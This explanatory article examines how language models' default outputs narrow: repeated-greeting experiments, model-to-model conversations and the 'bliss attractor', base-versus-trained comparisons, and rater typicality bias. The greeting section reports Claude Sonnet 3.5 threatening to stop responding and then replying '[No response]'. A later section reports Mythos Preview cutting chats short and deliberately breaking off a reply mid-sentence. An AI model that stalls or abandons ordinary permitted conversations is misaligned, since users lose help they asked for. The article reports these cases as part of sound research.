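Without the template, the model lost all its gains from chat training on the first two tests and recovered its losses on the other two. On these measures it behaved much more like a base model than an assistant. A model trained to judge quality also rated its answers to ordinary requests lower.

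A malfunction doesn't explain all of the extra variety. The researchers trained another copy on instructions without chat markers and tested it in the same format. On eight of the nine kinds of task, this copy gave more varied answers than the copy that used a template in both training and testing. On short stories, the score was 0.36 with the template throughout and 0.40 without it throughout, while the template-trained copy reached 0.47 when it ran without its template. About a third of the gain on that task therefore remained when the training matched the test, and the rest probably came from the mismatch. These figures come from one small model, and the balance could be different in a large one.

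The list of favourite subjects is a poor description of what people see in a chat app, because the app always adds a template and the assistant would often just ask what they want. Outsiders also can't easily repeat the experiment on closed models, because the companies behind those models control the template.

The design is more useful for studying what an open model retains from training, although it can't show which stage of training was responsible. None of the sixteen models was a base model, so it is unknown whether gpt-oss would have written so much about algorithms before OpenAI trained it as an assistant.

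## The same short message many times in one conversation

Without the chat template, a model has no sign that anyone is talking to it. Typing "hi" a hundred times in an ordinary chat keeps the template but adds almost no other information. The transcript still grows with every turn. If the model's replies average 50 words, the hundredth "hi" comes after 99 earlier ones and nearly 5,000 words of the model's own text.

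The design therefore largely measures how a model continues from what it has already written, which can matter within a few turns. One user asked a model ten times in a single chat for a random number from 1 to 10 and got each number exactly once. Ten fair, independent draws would do this about once in 2,800 attempts. People are more likely to post surprising chats than dull ones, but this result matches what Vo and colleagues found with GPT-4o's digits. It is fairly clear what a good set of random numbers looks like, but there is no such standard for judging the fortieth reply to "hi".

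### From greeting to epic

Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview, a company report on the new model's abilities and safety, gives the fullest account of such conversations. They followed a fairly consistent pattern. For roughly seven turns, the model expressed confusion and remarked on the repetition. It then started some form of entertainment, such as a story, a series of fun facts or a newsletter, and made it more elaborate over 50 to 100 turns, often with a climax at a round number. Eventually its replies shrank to one or two emojis or just "hi".

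In one conversation, eleven animals from a land called Hi-topia went on a quest to confront a villain named "Lord Bye-ron, the Ungreeter". In another, each greeting added a floor to a tower that started as a house and rose past Mars and Saturn. A third included a schedule with a haiku at greeting 15, a screenplay at 20 and "Transcendence" at 50. In several of the stories, the model kept a running count, which gives it material that a single "hi" doesn't. For instance, it can mention that the forty-seventh greeting falls on a prime number or that the hundredth is a milestone.

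The stories often dealt with loneliness or a wish to be heard, and some of their mysterious figures seemed to stand for the user or the model. The theme may come from the situation rather than from the model writing about itself, since a stranger who says hello a hundred times and never adds anything would suggest loneliness to most writers.

Anthropic calls the conversations "creative and unique" and also describes a common arc. Both can be true, because how similar the conversations are depends on what one compares. No two would match word for word, and few would share a plot. But most might count as the same answer if an annotator recorded only whether a conversation went from confusion to an escalating game to a few emojis.

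Anthropic writes that Mythos Preview was the first model whose responses it studied "at scale" in this way, but doesn't report the number of conversations, the share that followed the arc, the system prompt or the temperature. Mythos Preview also wrote the story summaries that Anthropic quotes, and may have made its own transcripts sound grander or more coherent than a human reader would. A researcher repeating the study would have to count conversations rather than replies, since a hundred turns of one story are a single observation of the arc. Estimating the share of conversations that turn into stories to within ten percentage points either way would take about a hundred conversations, or 10,000 replies at a hundred per conversation.

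For earlier models there are only anecdotes from one-off tests:

- Claude Sonnet 3.5 gave increasingly irritated replies and warned that it would stop responding. When the user carried on, it answered "[No response]".
- Claude Opus 3 dwelt on the rhythmic, meditative quality of the ritual and invited the user to move on whenever they were ready.
- Claude Opus 4 listed a fun fact about each number.
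- Claude Opus 4.6 produced musical parodies.

One conversation can't separate a model's habit from a chance result, so these four apparently distinct personalities may not be typical of the models. Even if Opus 4.6 wrote parodies in only one conversation out of ten, a single test would have a 10% chance of producing them. It is also unclear from the account whether the four tests used the same settings or the same number of greetings.

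Anthropic's later cards for Claude Opus 4.8, Claude Fable 5, Claude Opus 5 and Claude Fable 5.1 have no section on repeated greetings. Outsiders can run the test on those models, but they can't easily check the original result, because Anthropic gave Mythos Preview only to selected partners for defensive cybersecurity work.

### What the repetition tells the model

There is good reason to doubt that any of these replies show default behaviour. A hundred bare greetings contain no request, but they are strong evidence that the user is testing the model or playing with it, because hardly anyone sends them for any other reason.

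Suppose, with invented numbers, that one in a thousand people who open a chat with "hi" is testing or playing. These people send another bare "hi" after 90% of replies, while everyone else does so after 5%. Each repeat then multiplies the odds that the user is testing or playing by 0.90 ÷ 0.05, or 18. (Odds are the probability that something is true divided by the probability that it isn't.) The odds start at about 0.001 and reach 5.8 after three repeats, which is a probability of about 85%. After the fourth repeat, the probability is about 99%.

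The real figure would probably rise more slowly, since a person with a faulty app might also send "hi" many times. But post-training rewards replies that suit the situation, and by the fifth greeting the situation has clearly changed. A long run of greetings may therefore show how a model treats someone who is playing with it, which may differ from how it greets a stranger.

The model's own replies also change what the next greeting means, so the repeated "hi" soon stops being an empty message. Mythos Preview often invited the user to continue, with lines such as "Say it. I'm ready." A user who then sends "hi" has accepted the invitation and in effect requested another chapter. In other replies, the model tried to get the user to say something different and stressed how enthusiastically it would answer any other message. The next "hi" then amounts to a refusal.

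An experimenter could separate the effect of repeated wording from the effect of empty content by varying the greetings, using "hello", "hey" and "good morning" instead of the same word each time. A hundred different greetings would still be odd, though, so the conversation might look like a game either way.

A more direct way to test that suspicion is to give the model a reason for the repetition. The user could first explain that a keyboard test is sending "hi" automatically and that nobody is reading the replies. If the model still wrote about animals and towers, the stories would not depend on a playful audience. If it settled into one-line acknowledgements, the stories were probably a response to what the repetition implied about the user.

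The most informative comparison would change the model's earlier replies while keeping the greetings the same, which an API often allows. One version could contain fifty greetings, each followed by "Hello! How can I help?", and another the same greetings with the model's original story. If the fifty-first reply starts a story in both versions, the greetings alone are enough to prompt one. If it does so only in the second, the model is mainly continuing its earlier text. Fixing the transcript also makes repeated samples of the fifty-first reply independent, so the experimenter can compute a modal share for it.

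The software behind *The Goldborg Variations*, a project in which models write successive variations on a piece of music code, already has options for controlling which earlier versions the model sees. One includes the original piece in every prompt, and another includes every Nth version as history. Using the same options in a greeting experiment would help show whether the stories depend on the full transcript or only on the last few replies.

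### Taps and countdowns

Two informal experiments come close to some of these comparisons. In one, from early 2026, an experimenter sent models messages that repeated the word "tap", with the number of taps following a pattern such as 3, 5, 7 and 11. The models replied playfully, replied seriously or guessed at the pattern. Unlike a repeated "hi", these messages change from turn to turn and contain a small puzzle, so a guess is a reasonable answer and only weak evidence of how a model responds to an empty message.

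A reader who tried the taps on gpt-oss-120b got mostly serious replies at medium reasoning effort, more playful ones with emojis at low effort, and more guesses at high effort. The reader gave no counts, but the result is plausible because longer reasoning gives the model more opportunity to detect that the numbers are prime. If the result holds up, any description of the model's default reply has to include the effort setting.

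In *Does AI Get Bored?*, Kellogg (2025) explained the lack of a task to more than a dozen models by telling each one that it had ten hours to use however it wanted. He then replied to every message only with the time remaining, which was based on how much text the model had written. GPT-5, for example, had a budget of 100,000 tokens, so after 30,000 tokens the next message was "7 hours and 0 minutes to go".

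Many models ended up repeating nearly the same message, which Kellogg calls collapse. DeepSeek V3 asked what the countdown was for and offered to set a reminder, then four simulated minutes later asked again in almost the same words. DeepSeek R1, a version of that model trained to reason, wrote more than five pages in a single turn on how to convert hours and minutes into minutes. Kimi K2 wrote poems about time passing and, when it had a drawing tool, drew clock faces. Only GPT-5 had entire conversations without collapse. In one, it planned a routine and kept to it, inventing a programming language, writing a five-part story and practising memory exercises.

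Kellogg suspects that training models to pursue goals with tools makes them better at escaping repetition. His comparison of DeepSeek V3 with R1 fits this idea, but GPT-5 nano mostly got stuck, even though he thinks its training was nearly the same as GPT-5's. He attributes this to its smaller size. He doesn't say how many times he ran each model, and his comparison table consists of judgements such as "sometimes" and "mostly". The ten-hour length also favours models that write long replies, because they need fewer replies to fill the time and so have fewer chances to repeat themselves. At four minutes a reply, DeepSeek V3 would have needed about 150. The experiment is therefore useful for showing the kinds of reply models can give, but not for ranking the models.

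The keyboard-test comparison also has a problem. Kellogg had told the models that the time was theirs, yet they most often focused on the user's needs. DeepSeek V3 treated the countdown as if someone wanted help with a timer. An explanation at the start of a conversation may lose its influence when every later message looks like something else, so an experimenter would have to check that the replies still reflect it.

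### Two copies of the same model

In all these experiments, a person or a script supplies half of the turns. Self-interaction replaces that person or script with a second copy of the model, so each copy's reply becomes the other's next prompt. Anthropic ran 200 such conversations for each of several Claude models. Each conversation lasted 30 turns and began with some version of "You may act freely in this open-ended context".

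The older models mostly discussed consciousness, which was the dominant topic in 72% of Claude Sonnet 4's conversations. The share was below 5% for Claude Opus 4.6 and Mythos Preview. Opus 4.6 most often discussed the performative side of the exchange (46%), and Claude Haiku 4.5 discussed the conversation itself (50%). Half of Mythos Preview's conversations centred on uncertainty, usually about its own experience. It often opened by asking the other copy for an unrehearsed answer about how things seemed to it.

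The conversations also ended differently. In 32% of those between copies of Claude Opus 4.1, the messages turned into long runs of capitalised affirmations, infinity symbols and celebratory emojis. Anthropic had described this pattern in Claude Opus 4 in 2025 and named it the "spiritual bliss attractor state". An attractor is a state that a process tends to reach from many starting points. According to *The Claude Bliss Attractor*, an essay on the blog Astral Codex Ten, Anthropic said it had not produced the behaviour on purpose.

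The pattern did not appear in models from the 4.5 generation onward, though with 200 conversations per model, the true rate for each could still be as high as about 1.5% by the rule of three. Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Opus 4.6 instead ended up exchanging single emojis in 66% and 57% of conversations. In 55% of Mythos Preview's conversations, the copies stayed coherent to the end but kept returning to their inability to finish. The 95% interval for that last figure is about 48% to 62%, so the main differences between models are much larger than sampling error.

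Emoji counts differed even more. Opus 4.1 averaged 1,306 per conversation, Mythos Preview 37 and Opus 4.5 only 0.2. If nearly all of Opus 4.1's emojis came from the 32% of its conversations that ended in bliss, those conversations averaged about 4,000 each. The models also used different emojis. The older models used stars and infinity signs, several later ones used waving hands and thumbs-up, and Mythos Preview used seedlings and ocean waves.

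Anthropic sees distinct "personalities" in these results but is unsure whether the word means more than trained habits of style. The greeting anecdotes give a reason for doubt, because what a model talks about clearly depends on who or what it is talking to. Opus 4 answered repeated greetings with number trivia, although copies of it in conversation drifted towards spiritual bliss. Mythos Preview wrote animal epics for a user who said only "hi" and discussed uncertainty with a copy of itself. The endings are more consistent, since both kinds of Mythos Preview conversation could shrink to little more than emojis.

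In early 2026, a researcher extended the method to models from other companies. Pairs of copies of the same model received a standard "helpful assistant" system prompt and one of five opening lines, then talked for 30 turns. Copies of GPT-5.2 tended to design systems and write technical specifications. Grok 4.1 Fast produced increasingly wild strings of invented words. Claude models wrote about stillness and letting the conversation rest. The results were roughly consistent across the five openings, but there were only a handful of conversations per model. All five openings also urged the model to explore freely, which may itself encourage a certain kind of talk.

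The researcher therefore tried to change GPT-5.2's usual behaviour. With an instruction to avoid its habitual systems, maths and code, a conversation began normally but had produced a branching decision system by turn 22. When the opening line also asked for a conversation about climbing, the copies stayed on climbing in all three runs, but by the late turns they were analysing chains of failure in much the same way as they had designed protocols. The instruction changed the subject and delayed the technical style but did not eliminate it. This is better evidence of a robust habit than more conversations from the same five openings would be.

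### How a small tilt can take over

*The Claude Bliss Attractor* attributes the endings to a small bias that builds up over many turns. It compares them to what happens when someone asks ChatGPT to reproduce an image, then to reproduce each copy in turn. If the model has a slight bias in how it draws people, the bias may be almost invisible in any single picture but produces a grotesque caricature after hundreds of copies. Similarly, a slight leaning towards spiritual subjects could take over a conversation in which nothing else sets the direction.

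An invented example shows how fast this can happen. Suppose the odds that a message is about some topic start at 0.01, or a probability of about 1%, and that each turn multiplies them by 1.1 because the transcript leans a little further that way:

odds after n turns = 0.01 × 1.1^n

The probability is still only 2.5% after ten turns, but it rises to about 54% after 50 turns (odds of 1.17) and above 99% after 100. A researcher who sampled first messages in separate sessions could easily dismiss the topic as rare.

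The outcome is very sensitive to the multiplier. With 1.05 instead of 1.1, the probability after 50 turns is about 10%. Two models that behave almost identically in ordinary use could therefore behave very differently by the end of a long conversation, so a 6,500-fold gap in emojis doesn't require a comparable gap in the underlying tendency. Some tendencies also shrink. When GPT-4o could see the digits it had already given, it gave its favourite digit less often, which corresponds to a multiplier below one.

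A process other than accumulation could also produce these endings. A conversation might have a fixed 1% chance at each turn of falling into a state that it never leaves, such as an exchange of single emojis, even if the transcript had not been drifting towards it. The two processes give different curves.

| Turn | Odds start at 0.01 and grow by 10% a turn | Fixed 1% chance per turn of getting stuck |
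|---|---|---|
| 10 | 2.5% | 10% |
| 25 | 10% | 22% |
| 50 | 54% | 39% |
| 100 | 99% | 63% |

Researchers can't tell a gradual build-up from a state that is hard to leave by measuring only the end of a conversation, because either process could produce the same figure with suitable parameters. They would need the share of conversations in each state at every turn. The feedback loops that Holtzman and colleagues described may build up gradually and then become hard to leave.

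The evidence on Claude only partly fits accumulation. The essay supposes that the initial leaning is tiny, and points out that Claude answers a question about flatworm genetics without any trace of spirituality, but that question sets the topic itself. In the example opening message that Anthropic prints for Opus 4, the model already asks the other copy what kind of consciousness it has. Consciousness also came up often when Tagliabue and Dung asked Opus 4 what it would most like to discuss. The topic may therefore need no build-up when the prompt is open and the partner is another AI. Accumulation is more useful for explaining the later change from sentences about consciousness to screens of infinity symbols.

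The essay suggests that the leaning arose because Anthropic trained Claude to be compassionate, open-minded and curious, and the model filled in the rest of a character with those traits, roughly a hippie. The essay calls this just a theory. The theory would also have to explain why the pattern disappeared in the 4.5 generation, unless that generation had a noticeably different character or Anthropic trained against the behaviour.

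Pairing different models is one way to test the idea, because a partner with other habits should interrupt the build-up. In one of the 2026 experiments, a Claude model and Grok 4.1 Fast invented a colour called "synchroil", wrote a covenant in its honour and performed a ritual. Claude then remarked that they were probably stuck in a loop, but Grok carried on, and the messages dwindled to silence. The partner changed the content but didn't prevent this ending. A proper test would use many pairs of models and count how many turns each pair took to become repetitive.

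### Conversations that can't end

The setup may cause part of the repetition. In a self-interaction experiment, the software keeps requesting messages until the turn limit, even if the copies have nothing left to discuss. Two people would hang up after saying goodbye, but a model can only write another goodbye, which the other copy then has to answer. Sonnet 3.5 answered repeated greetings with "[No response]" for the same reason, since that was as close as it could come to not replying.

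This matters most for Mythos Preview. Anthropic reports that the model also tends to wind down ordinary chats or try to have the last word earlier than the user expects. In one chat where the user pointed this out, it broke off a reply mid-sentence and later said this was deliberate. In a setup that doesn't let it stop, a model with this habit would likely produce the circular farewells that Anthropic observed. In one transcript, the two copies wrote part of a sonnet together, thanked each other, exchanged handshake emojis and promised that each symbol would be the last, but the next message was a turtle.

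Researchers could separate the habit from the setup by giving each copy a command that ends the conversation, as Wang and colleagues did for agents with free time. Many of the 55% of conversations that kept returning to the idea of ending might then have ended. The turn at which each model ended the conversation would be a more useful measure than the number of emojis it sent when it had no way to leave.

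## Comparing base and trained models to find where defaults come from

Transcripts from a finished model can't show which part of its training produced its habits. Suppose a chat model tells the atom joke in 71% of sessions. Its base model may already have told that joke 70% of the time when a text called for a joke, or it may have done so only 5% of the time before post-training raised the figure. Collecting more sessions from the chat model wouldn't help, because the 71% rate is consistent with both explanations.

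Researchers can tell them apart if they have copies of the model from several points in its training. They send every copy the same prompt under the same settings and look for the point where the share jumps. Post-training often has three stages. In supervised fine-tuning, the model learns to imitate example answers. In preference tuning, it learns from judgements about which answers are better. In the third stage, it gets rewards for correct results on tasks that software can check, such as maths problems. In the best-known kind of preference tuning, reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF), a separate reward model learns to predict human ratings, and the chat model learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly.

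Base and trained models are hardest to compare at the start of the sequence. A base model only continues text, so researchers usually have to change the prompt to get a joke out of it. Any difference between the models' outputs could then come from the prompt as well as the training.

### A wrong explanation in 2022

Conjecture's *Mysteries of mode collapse* (2022), a post by a researcher who writes as janus, was an early but flawed attempt at this comparison. It compared two OpenAI models, the base model davinci and the instruction-following text-davinci-002. Asked "are bugs real?", text-davinci-002 replied almost every time that there was no one answer to the question, even at temperature 1. It often gave its chosen tokens a probability above 99%. The base model's answers varied much more.

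The post also describes prompting the models for a random integer between 0 and 100. Davinci spread its probability fairly evenly, with a slight preference for 42, while text-davinci-002 strongly favoured 97. With other wordings of the prompt, text-davinci-002's most likely answer was usually 97, 33 or 42, with a probability between about 10% and 70%.

The original title of Janus's post attributed mode collapse to RLHF. Janus then learned from several sources that OpenAI had not trained text-davinci-002 with RLHF, removed the term from the title and apologised for spreading the mistake. The correction did not affect the observations. In the comments on *Update to Mysteries of mode collapse*, a reader pointed to OpenAI's newly published description of the training method, which was supervised fine-tuning on human-written demonstrations and on model outputs that raters had scored 7 out of 7.

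That description didn't settle the cause either. Jan Leike, then at OpenAI, had told another commenter that the top-rated outputs came from a mix of previously trained models, with few if any from base models. If some of those models had gone through RLHF, text-davinci-002 could have copied a habit that RLHF produced.

The comparison had another flaw. According to a comment on the follow-up post *RLHF does not appear to differentially cause mode-collapse*, text-davinci-002 was built on code-davinci-002, not davinci. The 2022 figures therefore mixed the effect of post-training with the difference between the two base models.

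The follow-up added text-davinci-003, which OpenAI did train with RLHF, as Scale's *How Much Better is OpenAI’s Newest GPT-3 Model?* explains. That model's answers did not collapse onto 97. Across four prompts for random numbers, the base model was not consistently more varied than the trained ones. The follow-up suggests that RLHF may even preserve variety because, unlike ordinary fine-tuning, it normally penalises the model for drifting from its starting point.

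A reader objected that the follow-up measured only how varied the next token was. A model could have many possible words at every step and still end every story with a wedding party, as one RLHF model had reportedly done. The same reader had found text-davinci-003's poems far more alike than text-davinci-002's. This is compatible with the follow-up's finding, since a random number takes one or two tokens and a poem takes hundreds. Comparing training stages can therefore give different results for numbers and poems.

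### Where the variety goes

Some developers now release a copy of their model after every training stage, so researchers know how it was trained. Fortier, Chen and West (2026), in *Is Convergence Inevitable?*, used four such models, two from OLMo 3 and two from Tülu 3. They sent each copy the 100 open-ended requests from *Artificial Hivemind*, repeating each request 50 times at temperature 1, and computed the average embedding similarity between answers to the same request.

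| Model | After supervised fine-tuning | After preference tuning | Final model |
|---|---|---|---|
| OLMo 3 7B | 0.790 | 0.822 | 0.831 |
| OLMo 3 32B | 0.812 | 0.837 | 0.837 |
| Tülu 3 8B | 0.706 | 0.802 | 0.807 |
| Tülu 3 70B | 0.732 | 0.819 | 0.815 |

Fortier and colleagues conclude that the answers have already converged after supervised fine-tuning, before training involves any judgement of quality. That fits OLMo well but Tülu less well. Schaeffer and colleagues found that two answers with different ideas typically score about 0.70 to 0.72 on requests from this set. The smaller Tülu model was at that level after supervised fine-tuning, and nearly all of its rise above it came with preference tuning. That range is only a rough guide, though.

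Later training made the answers more alike overall, but the requests that drew the most uniform answers after one training stage were nearly the same ones after the next, with rank correlations between 0.87 and 0.99.

The difference between OLMo and Tülu may come from their training data. Karouzos and colleagues followed three lines of Olmo 3, covering 13 models and 15 tasks. Two lines went through the same three stages with different data, and the third went straight from the base model to reinforcement learning. The loss of variety from the same method differed depending on the data used in earlier stages. A claim such as "supervised fine-tuning causes mode collapse" is therefore too general unless it specifies the data.

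Murthy, Ullman and Hu (2024), in *One fish, two fish, but not the whole sea*, attribute more of the default behaviour to preference tuning. They tested whether a model could stand in for a population of people who think differently from one another. They asked the model which colour it most associated with each of 199 words, such as "chalk", and simulated 150 people by changing the text before the question. Each simulated person answered twice. If answers differ more between two people than between each person's own two attempts, the people probably hold different associations and aren't just answering at random.

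People scored 15.82 on this measure, and every model scored well below that. Preference tuning lowered the score by about 0.5 on average, so it probably explains only a small part of the gap. A second task used questions such as whether a finch is more similar to a whale or a penguin. The estimated probability that a group of people held more than one concept of the same thing was 0.43 for animals and 0.69 for politicians. Preference tuning lowered this probability for models by about 0.08.

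Murthy and colleagues write that this training reduces diversity compared with base or instruction-tuned models. But they tested only one base model, Llama 2 7B, and excluded it because too many of its answers were invalid, so their comparison starts after supervised fine-tuning. The two papers agree where they overlap, since the similarity scores in the table also rise with preference tuning in all four models.

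Researchers disagree about what base models are like before post-training. Many say that base models are varied and that post-training causes the loss of variety. Fortier and colleagues think the narrow preferences are in the base model from the start, and that post-training mostly brings them out.

### Four extra words

To test this, Fortier and colleagues asked three base models for metaphors about time, nostalgia, doubt, language and hope, 100 times per topic. They used three kinds of prompt:

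- The plain prompt read "Here is a metaphor about time: time is", and the model continued from there.
- The few-shot prompt first listed three familiar metaphors, such as life as a journey and love as a battlefield.
- The assistant-style prompt was the plain one with "Sure! Happy to help." in front.

With the plain prompt, the models compared time to things as different as a rubber band and a worm, although some comparisons were already more common than others. The assistant-style prompt, which added four words, made the answers much more alike. The table gives the most common comparison under that prompt.

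| Topic | Llama 3.1 8B | OLMo 3 7B | Qwen3 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time | river, 87% | thief, 85% | thief, 76% |
| Nostalgia | time machine, 30% | blanket, 31% | ghost, 16% |
| Doubt | shadow, 51% | shadow, 30% | shadow, 37% |
| Language | bridge, 21% | bridge, 56% | bridge, 43% |
| Hope | light, 33% | candle, 29% | lighthouse, 34% |

For time, these base models' comparisons are about as concentrated as those of finished chat models. No training took place between the conditions, so post-training can't be necessary for this kind of narrowing. The effect is much weaker for nostalgia and hope, though the most common comparisons for hope are all sources of light. The plain prompt's output may also look more varied than it is, because it was messier and the software that extracted each comparison sometimes failed to find it.

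One possible explanation is that the base models were imitating chatbots. Recent training text contains plenty of chatbot answers, many of which begin with "Sure! Happy to help." Fortier and colleagues suspect something similar of Qwen3, which converged with less prompting than the others. The base model would then be narrow only because it had learned from earlier chat models' answers on the web. A base model trained only on text from before ChatGPT would be a good test.

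Imitation of chatbots can't fully explain the convergence, because the few-shot prompt also produced it and contains no assistant phrases. With that prompt, the convergence depended on how conventional the examples were. When the examples were three well-known metaphors, 82% of the answers about time used a river and 17% a thief. With three less usual ones, involving a library, a garden and a kettle, the river fell to 27%, and 71% of the answers were spread over 26 other comparisons. A list of clichés makes another cliché more likely, and the context of a helpful assistant's reply may have a similar effect.

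A base model therefore has no single default to compare with the chat model's. Its spread of answers depends on whether it is continuing a list of clichés, an assistant's reply or a bare sentence. Someone who samples the bare sentence will find that post-training destroyed variety, but will find little variety to destroy when sampling the assistant's reply. Both results can be correct. Post-training certainly changes how the model treats an ordinary request, since it makes the assistant's reply the usual continuation.

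Later training can also change which answer is most common. The base version of OLMo 3 7B mostly called time a thief, but in the sample answers the paper prints from its later versions, time is a river at every stage. Llama's most common answer for nostalgia changed from a time machine to a photograph after fine-tuning. The narrow range of answers may come from the base model even where the most common answer does not.

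### Planting a metaphor

Changing the training data is a stronger test of cause. Fortier and colleagues fine-tuned the Llama 3.1 8B base model on 950 ordinary conversations and 30 metaphor requests with answers. None of the 30 used the five test topics or their usual comparisons, so they taught only the form. The researchers then asked the model to "Write a metaphor about time" 100 times, and did the same for the other four topics. Clear favourites appeared for every topic except hope, where the answers were more spread out.

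They next added one metaphor per topic to the data and trained again from the base model. In one version, the added metaphor used the existing favourite. In another, it used food, so that time became a sandwich and nostalgia a cupcake from a bakery that had closed. The table gives the share of answers that used the original favourite when the researchers trained all of the model's weights. (In their main experiments they trained a small add-on, which gave similar results.)

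| Topic and favourite | Form only | One example of the favourite added | One food example added |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time, river | 57% | 90% | 39% |
| Nostalgia, photograph | 79% | 75% | 32% |
| Doubt, shadow | 20% | 39% | 16% |
| Language, map | 31% | 59% | 18% |
| Hope, seed | 30% | 60% | 26% |

One extra example of the most common comparison roughly doubled its share of answers for three topics and made it almost universal for time. The food comparisons never appeared, even though the test prompt was the same as the one used in training. In the main experiments, examples of the sixth most common comparison also had little effect, and that comparison appeared in only 1% to 12% of answers.

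Fortier and colleagues conclude that fine-tuning can amplify convergence but not introduce it. Their own results show that this depends on how many times an answer appears in the data. The model did learn the sandwich metaphor when they included five to seven copies, and seven examples are still less than 1% of the set. They reply that even one copy is a generous test, because chat models converge on many answers that probably never occur in their fine-tuning data. This is a fair point about the river metaphor, but it is weaker for jokes, poems and greetings, which commercial training sets may well contain many times.

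In the food examples, the share of photographs also fell from 79% to 32% after the model had trained on the cupcake, although no answer mentioned a cupcake. The conclusion doesn't mention this effect. With 100 answers per condition, the drop is too large to be sampling error alone, though chance differences between training runs might explain some of it. The strange example may have weakened the model's old favourite without becoming a new one. If so, unusual training data could increase variety even when the model doesn't learn the unusual answers.

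The experiment covers one small model and one kind of request, and the researchers didn't examine the text that the base model learned from. A preliminary check suggested that the frequency of each comparison in that text isn't enough to predict which one the model will favour. The experiment therefore traces the river to the original training but doesn't explain why it arose there.

Fine-tuning can also move a model's answers towards a chosen distribution. Jo (2026), in *Distributional Alignment of LLMs and Its Generalization Properties*, used questions from the game show *Family Feud*, such as "Besides books, name something people read." Of the people surveyed, 49 said magazines and 43 said newspapers. Jo trained Llama 3.2 1B, a small chat model, on a tenth of the 8,714 questions to give each answer as often as people did. The model then generated 100 answers per question.

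After training, the model's average distance from the human answers fell from 0.74 to 0.67 on questions it had not trained on, where 0 is a perfect match and 1 is no overlap. The share of these questions where none of its answers matched a human answer fell from about 30% to 20%. The improvement was modest, and the trained model lost some of its creative ability on other tasks. This before-and-after design suits short questions because the question stays fixed and the human survey provides a standard that most studies of defaults lack.

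### Why raters could narrow a model

If preference tuning reduces variety, the people who judge the answers may be part of the reason. Zhang, Yu and colleagues (2025) argue in *Verbalized Sampling* that raters favour familiar text, which they call typicality bias. They connect it to findings in psychology, such as that people tend to like things they have met before and to trust text that is easy to read.

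Their argument starts from the reward that an answer earns:

reward = true quality + α × log p_base(answer)

Here p_base is the probability that the base model gives the answer, which stands in for how familiar the answer is, and α is the strength of the bias. (The full formula has another term that depends only on the prompt and cancels out.) RLHF looks for a model that earns a high average reward without moving too far from the base model, and a number β sets how heavily it penalises the distance. This problem has a known solution:

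p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer) × exp(reward ÷ β)

The symbol ∝ means that the results still have to be rescaled to add up to one. Putting the reward into the solution gives

p_new(answer) ∝ p_base(answer)^γ × exp(true quality ÷ β), with γ = 1 + α ÷ β

When several answers are equally good, the quality term is the same for all of them and cancels, so their probabilities are proportional to the base model's probabilities raised to the power γ. A temperature below 1 has the same effect, but on single tokens instead of whole answers.

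As an invented example, suppose three equally good jokes have probabilities of 0.5, 0.3 and 0.2 in the base model, with α at 0.5 and β at 0.1. Then γ is 6, and the jokes end up with probabilities of about 0.95, 0.04 and 0.004. Even a weak bias among raters can have this effect, because a small β amplifies it. The raters can find all three jokes equally funny, as long as they tend to favour the more familiar one.

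The researchers checked for the bias in HelpSteer, a public collection of answers that people had rated separately for correctness and overall helpfulness. They compared 6,874 pairs of answers, where both answers in a pair responded to the same prompt and had the same correctness rating. Answers that a base model found more probable tended to get higher helpfulness ratings. The estimate of α was 0.57 ± 0.07 with one base model and 0.65 ± 0.07 with another.

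This is good evidence that raters favour probable text, but weaker evidence that familiarity is the reason. Two answers can be equally correct while one is clearer or better organised, and a base model may well assign the clearer one a higher probability. Some of the measured bias would then be a reasonable judgement of quality. The estimates also can't be used directly in the formula for γ, because the researchers averaged the log-probability over tokens, whereas the formula uses the probability of the whole answer.

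The formula raises probabilities to a power, which doesn't change their order, so among equally good answers, the base model's most likely answer should also be the trained model's. *Mysteries of mode collapse* reports that text-davinci-002's ranking of numbers seemed unrelated to davinci's, but text-davinci-002 was not trained in the way the formula assumes, and davinci was not its base model. OLMo's change from thief to river also seems to contradict the prediction, but the researchers prompted the base and trained versions differently. A clean test would score the same list of answers after the same text in both models.

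If training had only sharpened the distribution, raising the temperature should also largely undo the effect. When Janus tried this with text-davinci-002, the answers about bugs barely changed at a temperature of 1.4 and soon turned into nonsense at 1.9. The test is imperfect because temperature acts on one token at a time, but it suggests that training did more than sharpen the distribution. Jo found a similar limit on survey questions. The best single temperature reduced the average distance from human opinion from 0.22 to 0.17, while fine-tuning reduced it to 0.13 on new questions because it could also change how the answers ranked.

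Human raters can't be the only source of the narrowing, either. Murthy and colleagues had to leave out one base model, whose partner was the only model in the study trained on human preferences. In every remaining complete pair, the preferences came from other AI models, which may share the bias or have learned it from people. *Is the Judge Its Twin?* (2026) reports that post-training makes a model's own writing more predictable but barely increases its preference for predictable writing when it acts as a judge. This is evidence against a simple feedback loop in which each round of training produces a judge with even narrower preferences.

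Typicality bias also doesn't directly explain convergence during supervised fine-tuning, when the model only imitates examples. It could contribute if people chose those examples for being good, as they did with the outputs rated 7 out of 7. The two accounts would then fit together reasonably well, because the base model produces some outputs more often than others, and people who select or rate text tend to favour those outputs.

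### Asking for five answers at once

Zhang and colleagues reasoned from their theory that if training has pushed a model towards the most typical reply, users can get variety by making a request whose most typical reply is varied. The most typical response to a request for a coffee joke is one particular joke, but if the user asks for five, it is a list, and lists of jokes rarely repeat an item. Their method, verbalized sampling, asks for several answers and a probability for each, in the hope that the model will then approximate the distribution of answers it learned as a base model.

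In the paper's example, a model asked five times for a coffee joke gave the same one each time, about coffee that files a police report because it got mugged. When asked for five jokes with their probabilities, it gave five different ones, including "What do you call sad coffee? Depresso."

The researchers tested the method on poems, stories and jokes with closed, open and reasoning models, collecting 30 answers for each of 100 prompts per task. They scored variety as 100% minus the average embedding similarity and averaged the scores over models.

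| Task | One answer at a time | Five in a list | Five with probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|
| Poems | 11.4% | 18.3% | 21.9% |
| Stories | 22.2% | 29.6% | 34.7% |
| Jokes | 30.0% | 58.8% | 62.5% |

Human readers saw the same pattern. On a scale from 1 (very similar) to 4 (very dissimilar), they rated pairs of jokes 1.83 for single requests, 2.93 for lists and 3.01 for lists with probabilities. Most of the gain for jokes therefore comes from asking for a list. For stories, a plain list barely raised the rating, from 2.74 to 2.76, but adding probabilities raised it to 3.06.

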